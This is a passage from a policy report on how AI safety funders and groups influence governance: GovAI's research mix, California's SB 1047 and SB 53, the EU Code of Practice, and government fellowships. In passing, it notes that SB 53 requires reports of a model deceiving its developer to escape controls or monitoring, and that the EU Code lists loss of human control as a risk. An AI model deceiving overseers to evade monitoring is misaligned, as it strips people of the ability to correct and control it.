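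Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in the report for 2023 that policymakers had "quite abruptly" awakened to the possible effects of AI. Governments and companies felt pressure to act but did not know what to do, and concrete policy proposals were scarce. GovAI responded by greatly expanding its contact with governments. It wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to a ministry, and advised American agencies on matters such as export controls for computer chips.

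In April 2025 GovAI moved from Oxford to central London, partly to be nearer to policymakers. It had spent comparatively little time with US policymakers in 2024, but in 2025 it hired two visiting researchers to inform American decisions on AI, and in October it held its first fellowship in Washington.

This is good evidence that GovAI does more policy work than it did in 2022. It is less clear from its publications whether that work replaced other work. For January 2023 to March 2024, GovAI lists 37 papers and reports, 7 pieces of policy advice, 10 blog posts and 5 opinion articles. Judging by their titles, three of the 37 papers and reports are clearly long-horizon research. One is *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and the other two set out scenarios for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities).

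A broader definition of long-horizon research could also include papers on international institutions for advanced AI and on a coordinated pause in its development. Most of the other papers deal with regulation, risk management in companies, or computing hardware. Long-horizon research therefore made up perhaps a tenth or a fifth of GovAI's papers in this period. The list starts just after ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show whether the proportion was higher before. Dafoe's 2018 agenda suggests it was, but an agenda describes what a group hopes to study, and GovAI's early staff also wrote about current policy.

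Some later work is useful for both purposes. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published a report on bioterrorism that converts AI models' test results into estimates of risk. In one scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, though all were highly uncertain.

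An AI company could use Righetti's method to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes it applied research. A funder could use the same figures to compare bioterrorism with other routes to catastrophe, which is a strategic question. Another GovAI report that month compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and found little difference. That finding matters to current American policy on where companies build, but has little to do with what governance should ultimately aim for.

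GovAI planned to expand both its policy work and its long-horizon research in 2026. It wanted to increase its research team by 25–50%, to between 21 and 26 people. It intended to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, and to study what happens when AI automates AI research, long a central question in forecasting transformative AI. The organisation has become much more useful to governments without giving up long-horizon research, but its accounts don't show how it divides its budget between the two.

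### Where experienced people work

Clarke guessed in 2022 that about 60 people worked on longtermist AI governance. GovAI alone had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and took 81 fellows that year, so the field has almost certainly grown. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because GovAI's staff total includes recruiters, an office manager and other operations staff, and fellows stay for only three months. If all 81 stayed for the full term, together they did about 20 years of full-time work.

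A fair comparison would reuse Clarke's definition of the field and count part-time work the same way. It would also have to record what people do and how long they have done it. A 2025 count divides the field into researchers and advocates, so it cannot show how many people moved from long-horizon research to policy development.

The best-known loss of experienced researchers, the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, had little to do with ChatGPT. The Oxford research centre, where GovAI began, produced much of the early academic work on existential risk and the long-term effects of AI. It closed in April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. In its closing statement, the institute attributed the closure to growing administrative difficulties with its host, the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it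 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

On that account, donors who wanted to expand the institute could not have done so for most of its last four years, so its closure did not result from a decision by funders to move money into policy. Its researchers still lost a place to work for a long time on questions that no government had asked, and a general rise in funding doesn't automatically replace one.

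Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving employees working on big-picture questions about AI, also left in 2025. Berger regretted losing them but thought it was a good sign that such people now had other places to go. He named METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and the research group Forethought. Forethought wrote in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it wants its research to lead to action more reliably.

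The departures are therefore poor evidence that fewer people do long-horizon research, but they may have affected how Coefficient Giving uses that research. Berger thought the funder increasingly needed researchers who could turn outside strategy work into decisions about grants. For example, a good theoretical paper on using AI labour to make AI safer needs much more work before it becomes a plan for funding such work. He said rebuilding an internal AI research team might be a priority for 2026.

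Some strategic work continued inside Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Claire Zabel, one of its managing directors, started a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Around the same time, it also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Both moves fit a shift towards nearer-term decisions, although Zabel's team still has to ask which goals are worth pursuing.

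The moves from GovAI are harder to interpret, because none of them shows a long-horizon researcher turning to policy development. Lennart Heim joined GovAI as a fellow with little experience, became a leading specialist on computing power within two years, and then went to RAND to lead a programme on technical governance. He was already doing applied research, so he changed employer more than subject. Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, who had mainly managed programmes and partnerships, left for the AI company Anthropic.

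Experienced people may be the scarcest resource in the next few years. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, but that there are too few advisers to find and assess projects. Coefficient Giving has an obvious interest in making those jobs sound important. If the claim is even roughly right, funders will be recruiting from the same small group of people who understand the strategic questions. Some may leave research to assess grants, so spending on long-horizon research could keep rising while the number of experienced people doing it falls.

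## How funded groups help draft legislation

Two California bills show how groups funded by AI safety donors take part in lawmaking. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both, and nonprofit organisations promoted them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) describes SB 53 as "commonsense guardrails" for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

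### Finding a problem and a legislator

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author. A sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes the bill, or takes it up early, and works to get it passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors for that bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice, now Encode, is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy.

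They chose to address catastrophic harm. The March 2024 version of the bill covered models that could, for example, make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which probably mattered most to Economic Security California Action. When SB 53 later became law, the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) mentioned access to computing power before the safety rules.

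The groups also had to choose a legislature. According to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency*, the Center for AI Safety and related groups worried that Trump would undo President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of powerful models share test results with the government. A state law would survive a change of president. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener doubted Congress would pass anything substantial soon. California also had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

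At this stage a charity's work usually becomes lobbying for tax purposes. This includes staff time spent preparing a request to a legislator or drafting clauses for a sympathetic senator.

### The sponsors' funding

Open Philanthropy stopped funding the Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to SB 1047's first sponsor, a few months before Wiener introduced the bill. It had given the charity $5,160,000 for general support, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records another $4,025,729 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) records a last payment of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. The first grant page describes the charity's work as technical research and field-building, and the two later pages add advocacy.

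The year starting in October 2023 ended just after the veto of SB 1047, so Open Philanthropy's money was probably still supporting the charity throughout the campaign for the bill. But the bill's sponsor was the charity's separate action fund, and these grants went to the charity itself.

Jaan Tallinn's money went more directly to the sponsors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations of $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for Secure AI Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already awarded Secure AI Project $520,000 through its faster grants. Secure AI Project took the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's place as a sponsor of SB 53, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's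 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Encode and Secure AI Project thus received or could expect a little over $1 million in total, less than 2% of CSET's founding grant. Both awards were for general support, so they don't show how much either group spent on SB 53.

Encode also has donors from outside AI safety, and its *Donate* page lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and several others. The group refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, but has accepted donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

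Staff also connect the two campaigns. Secure AI Project's chief executive had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and, earlier, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. The largest funder's role is less clear. In 2025 Coefficient Giving listed SB 53 among the policy work it found valuable, and said it had funded "some but not all" of the work on that list.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

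To determine who must comply, both California bills start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives

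6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. A company can do this calculation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Compute is therefore a convenient trigger for duties that apply before or during training.

Researchers proposed such thresholds before legislators adopted them. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, some of them at AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggested, as one simple option, that regulators treat any general-purpose model above a certain level of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, as potentially dangerous. Three months later Biden's executive order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. According to the encyclopaedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener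 said that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order.

The timing suggests but does not prove that the paper influenced the law. Officials could have chosen the threshold of 10²⁶ operations without the paper, since it is a round number somewhat above the computation used to train the largest models of 2023. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth as high, at 10²⁵, and lets its regulator consider other measures, such as how many businesses use a model.

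The rest of SB 1047's definition of a covered model changed as the bill progressed. In March 2024, it also included models expected to perform about as well as one above the computing-power threshold. The words "in 2024" had been left in this definition by mistake, and Wiener agreed to delete them. They could have tied the law to the performance of 2024 models, which developers can match with less computing power each year.

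By the time the Legislature passed the bill, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. That is one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations at the compute threshold. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use twice as much compute before the bill applied. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill would also have covered a modified version of such a model if someone spent at least $10 million modifying it.

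SB 53 replaced a test based on the model's cost with one based on the company's size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, but the main ones apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model under the lighter rules. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order, even though Trump had revoked the order by then.

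### Duties, penalties and amendments in SB 1047

SB 1047 began as a demanding bill. Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not rule out such a capability would have needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

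The bill would also have required anyone who ran a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records on them for seven years. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

CalChamber (2024), which lobbies for California businesses, publicised objections to the bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. She thought it could weaken American competitiveness because so much progress in AI had come from openly shared software. CalChamber also quoted academic AI researchers who called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, shared the industry's concerns about innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark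 AI Safety Law*.

Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argues that opponents misdescribed what perjury means, what the shutdown requirement involved and which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to reassure open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch. Still, the early text threatened developers with perjury, and a small company might understandably have worried.

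Wiener made substantial concessions. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave oversight and enforcement to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It would have allowed civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to a person or property. A new Board of Frontier Models would still have issued guidance and revised the definition of a covered model.

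Negotiating amendments counts as lobbying whether a group sponsors or opposes the bill, and asking the governor to sign or veto it normally does too. This work is expensive for a charity because a bill may change many times in a session and someone has to respond to each version.

### The veto and the second bill

Newsom objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's rules didn't depend on where a company used its model. But he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wanted rules based on evidence about AI's capabilities and likely development.

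The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised further work on AI safety legislation the day Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models.

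The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, citing as a parallel the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and cancer. It proposed mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also warned against using any single measure to decide what the rules cover, and recommended a way to update both the thresholds and the kinds of measure used.

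Wiener's second bill began with less controversial parts of the first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes an early version that covered whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Wiener later added provisions on disclosure and incident reporting. The July version would still have allowed the attorney general to change the definition of a large developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

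In September, the Legislature amended the bill to answer its opponents. It removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

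| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that use 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train; large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training; risk assessment before release; outside audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
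| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages for harm or imminent threats to public safety | Penalties for breaking the law's own duties, but no new liability for harm that a model causes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million for a violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; whistleblowers can also sue over retaliation |
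| Changes to coverage | A new state board could make them | The Legislature must make them, on the advice of the Department of Technology |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their conduct, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited some conduct. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the safety framework, so a company with a weak plan can comply if it publishes the plan honestly and follows it. The law does make it harder for a company to break its promises. Whistleblowers who win can also recover their legal fees, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

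The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to its main duties.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Journalists can't obtain the reports through a public records request. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result.

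These limits weaken the law as an early warning system. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model but hasn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer has nothing to report under that heading. One important exception applies even when nobody has been harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

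### After a bill becomes law

SB 53 leaves several tasks to state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must set up the reporting system and publish anonymous summaries each year from January 2027. Outside groups can generally help with this work without it counting as lobbying.

The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers. Groups that know about training compute can contribute to that advice, but contributing is closer to lobbying because the recommendations concern new legislation.

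### New York and Congress

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Before it ran out of money, the Center for AI Policy tried to get Congress to pass a stronger law. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its mission as persuading Congress directly to pass strong AI safety legislation. Its staff wrote a model bill, which Congress never passed, to create a federal regulator with an Office of Standards that would update the compute thresholds. The public could have asked the regulator to act on new threats, and the regulator would have had to publish any exemptions it granted. The center estimated that a strict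 system of this kind would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion.

Congress could also override the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a statement published for SB 53's sponsors, Encode cited that defeat as a reason for California to act. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

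Some of the industry's objections to SB 53 were about whether the state or federal government should regulate AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued that the United States does better with national rules. SB 53 partly accommodates this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. But if Congress passed a weaker law that overrode state laws, groups that had spent years working on California legislation would have to start again with Congress.

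### How much the groups changed

The bill analyses list the sponsors of the two bills but not who wrote each clause. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, said her group had "worked with" Wiener and Newsom on SB 53. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes Encode as one of the main forces behind a letter from more than 20 organisations urging Newsom to support the bill. Economic Security California Action called the law the result of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy". Campaigners have reason to emphasise their part in a success, and neither group claimed to have written particular provisions.

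California might well have passed some kind of disclosure law in 2025 or 2026 without these sponsors, though it is hard to know. Senator Scott Wiener was already interested in AI and had announced that he planned to legislate before he introduced SB 1047. Large AI companies had also made voluntary safety commitments, and his office presented SB 53 as turning those commitments into law. Governor Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

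The opponents' influence on the text is easier to trace than the sponsors'. The Assembly committee listed each of the September 2025 changes and attributed them to opposition concerns, but there is no equivalent list of what the sponsors added. Several of the sponsors' apparent priorities survived from one bill to the next, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and CalCompute, but the working group had independently recommended incident reporting.

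The sponsors may have had their largest effect through SB 1047, even though Newsom vetoed it. The bill forced him to take a public position, and after the veto he commissioned the report on which Wiener based much of SB 53. Newsom acknowledged that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's potential threats. If Wiener could not have taken that bill as far without the sponsors, they deserve considerable credit for SB 53, even though the final text is much weaker than the one they first supported. Early drafts and the correspondence between Wiener's staff and the sponsors would be better evidence of the sponsors' influence than either side's press releases.

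## Standards input, agency advice and staff placed in government

SB 53 requires a system for reporting AI incidents, but California's Office of Emergency Services has to build it. Most AI laws leave similar work to officials or technical committees. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks" without specifying how to measure them. Groups funded by AI safety donors try to influence these details by helping write standards, answering agencies' requests for comment, and training people for government jobs. Most of this does not count as lobbying under US tax law.

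### How a standard gets written

A technical standard sets out requirements or methods that companies can follow, such as a procedure for testing whether an AI model would help somebody make a weapon. European and international standards committees consist largely of delegates from national standards bodies, which have their own committees of companies, academics and consumer groups. A think tank that wants to influence a European standard usually joins its national committee, then asks that committee to nominate the think tank's expert to the group writing the text.

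The group circulates drafts, and members send comments that identify a clause, explain the problem and propose new wording. An objection without replacement wording would probably change nothing. If a draft requires companies to report serious incidents "promptly", a researcher might propose "within 72 hours". A company might object that it needs longer to find the cause, and the group could settle on a short notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later.

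Approval depends on consensus rather than unanimity. In standards work, consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance. A persistent objector can therefore win changes without a majority, but has to keep attending meetings, sometimes for years, which is easier for large companies than for charities.

Setting standards is slow. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They missed the April 2025 deadline. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, were to apply from August 2025. The Act provided a quicker instrument for these rules, a code of practice.

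### The EU Code of Practice

Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes the Code as practical measures that model providers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. The institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists the duties the Code covers. All providers need a policy for complying with copyright law, for example. Those whose models exceed the EU's compute threshold must also test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

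On 30 July 2024, the European Commission's AI Office invited outsiders to help draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. An accompanying consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. About 1,000 stakeholders eventually participated, including representatives of EU governments (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The Commission organised them into four working groups and appointed independent experts as chairs.

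| Working group | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical ways to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake |

Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* linked her selection to her background in digital rights.

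The chairs and eight vice-chairs wrote the text, which gave them more influence than participants who could only comment on it. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues list Markus Anderljung of GovAI as one of the vice-chairs. He had co-written the 2023 paper proposing a compute threshold for regulation. GovAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, so a researcher at a funded group helped write the Code. But he was one of 13 people, most of them academics or other specialists with reputations of their own.

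Participants had two weeks, until midday on 28 November 2024, to comment on the first draft of the code. They could also question the chairs in meetings and answer polls. The chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and published a new draft three weeks after the deadline. They therefore had about 17 submissions to consider for each day between the deadline and the new draft, so a short comment with usable wording probably had a better chance than a long paper. Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, though the other participants were to receive the minutes.

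In the second draft, the chairs focused on clarifying the first, adding detail and adjusting the duties to the size of the provider and the risk. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) then set a deadline of 30 March for further comments from participants. The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every provider of a very powerful model must assess. Large-scale discrimination was on that list in the first draft, but the third moved it to a list of further risks that providers might consider, and civil society groups objected.

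The final Code, published in July 2025, requires these providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Most of the list matches the concerns of the largest AI safety funder. This overlap doesn't show that funded researchers were responsible for the change, because companies also had reason to want a shorter list.

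The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has endorsed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. Providers that don't follow it must show that they comply in another way, which the Future of Life Institute warns may take more time and effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. European standards could eventually replace the Code, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Researchers who worked on the Code would then have to defend its contents in the slower standards committees.

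### Answering American agencies

A US agency that wants outside advice usually publishes a question or a draft with a deadline, and anyone may reply without joining a committee or attending meetings. The agency must respond to significant objections if it is making a binding rule, but it can ignore the replies if it has only asked for information.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidance, asked for comments in July 2024 on draft guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models, and issued a revised draft in January 2025. A research group that had tested models could help by telling NIST which tests were practical. By contrast, the White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked in 2025 what its AI Action Plan should contain, and one more think tank paper can't have made much difference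 unless somebody there was already looking for it.

A written response takes a few days of staff time, so it is an attractive first project for a small group. The author normally has no chance to answer objections or see how officials use the advice, while people who work inside an agency can do both.

### Technical staff in the UK and US institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. The US government created a similar institute within NIST, with Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy.

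The two institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The UK institute also published Inspect, free software for testing AI models. An outside research group could have written similar software, but a government institute is better placed to persuade a company to provide a model before release.

Political leaders can change the work, though. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for assessing foreign AI systems, especially Chinese ones. Its researchers could still test for dangerous abilities, but they could not assume that their next project would concern the same risks.

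### How Horizon trains and places fellows

The Horizon Fellowship is the best-known programme for placing AI specialists in American government. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, conceived it while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship because Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have a charity to receive the money.

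Applicants for the 2027 Horizon fellowship answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the next steps. From January to March, fellows train part-time in memo writing, policy analysis and the workings of the federal government, ending with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach organisations that interest them, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place.

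Once fellows start, Horizon pays them and the host directs their work. Salaries have risen since 2023, and the senior level is new.

| Level | Typical experience | Base salary in 2023 | Base salary for 2027 | First placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years' work, no PhD | $70,000 | $78,000 | 6 months, think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least 3 years' work or a PhD | $105,000 | $130,000 | 12 months |
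| Senior fellow | At least 12 years' work | None | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Each fellow also receives $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. An ordinary fellow therefore costs $150,000 a year before relocation, and 35 would cost about $5.3 million, not counting Horizon's staff. Zwetsloot wanted pay high enough that technical people could afford to apply, but not so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

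By the start of 2026 more than 80 Horizon fellows had taken full-time placements, and Horizon was training another 35, its largest group so far, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. It also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for Horizon's first class of fellows in 2022, and Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Zwetsloot said he had always planned to find other donors. In 2024, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for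 Public Service*. Both organisations manage charitable accounts for other people, so it isn't clear from their names who chose to support Horizon.

### Politico's investigations

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

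Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

In a second investigation, in December 2023, Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, particularly for Section 4, which contained the reporting duties for developers of powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the investigation's main claims in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

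Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution to the order more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a recommendation can include paragraphs ready to paste into an order. Settling how much RAND contributed would require comparing its drafts with the final text.

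Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier. The overlap fits Politico's account but is weaker evidence, because several groups were making similar proposals and Alstott may have known what the White House was considering.

Cruz was a political opponent of the order, and he spent most of his letter accusing the Biden administration of wanting to censor speech. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Its money came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, not from OpenAI or Anthropic. But he was right that RAND had become a major grantee. It received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, compared with its early planning grant of $30,751.

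Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024) records a later, smaller gift of $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he assigned to a policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of which also went to policy training.

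### Private influence and the replies to it

Zwetsloot replied to the concern about Horizon in an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy published at the end of November 2023, nearly seven weeks after Politico's first article. He said that he had run the programme independently, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. He added that some former employees of AI companies criticise those companies because of what they saw there. Fellows had also worked on subjects far from existential risk, including the government's free Covid tests and technology infrastructure in Africa.

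Horizon's placements are not obviously partisan. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and Horizon denies screening applicants for their opinions. Some fellows have published essays opposing heavy AI regulation or disputing the most alarming claims about AI, so it would be hard to direct the fellows towards a single bill.

Coefficient Giving has defended its choice of grantees in more general terms, citing two studies by groups it had funded as evidence that it supports people who disagree. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, by RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. RAND evidently did not feel obliged to reach the more worrying conclusion, but both studies concerned a risk the funder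 had chosen to emphasise.

The funder often considers proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive, and it is usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. Politico's critics were therefore right that its priorities differed from those of people who wanted Congress to start with discrimination or consumer protection. A list of placements doesn't show whether the fellows carried the funder's priorities into their offices.

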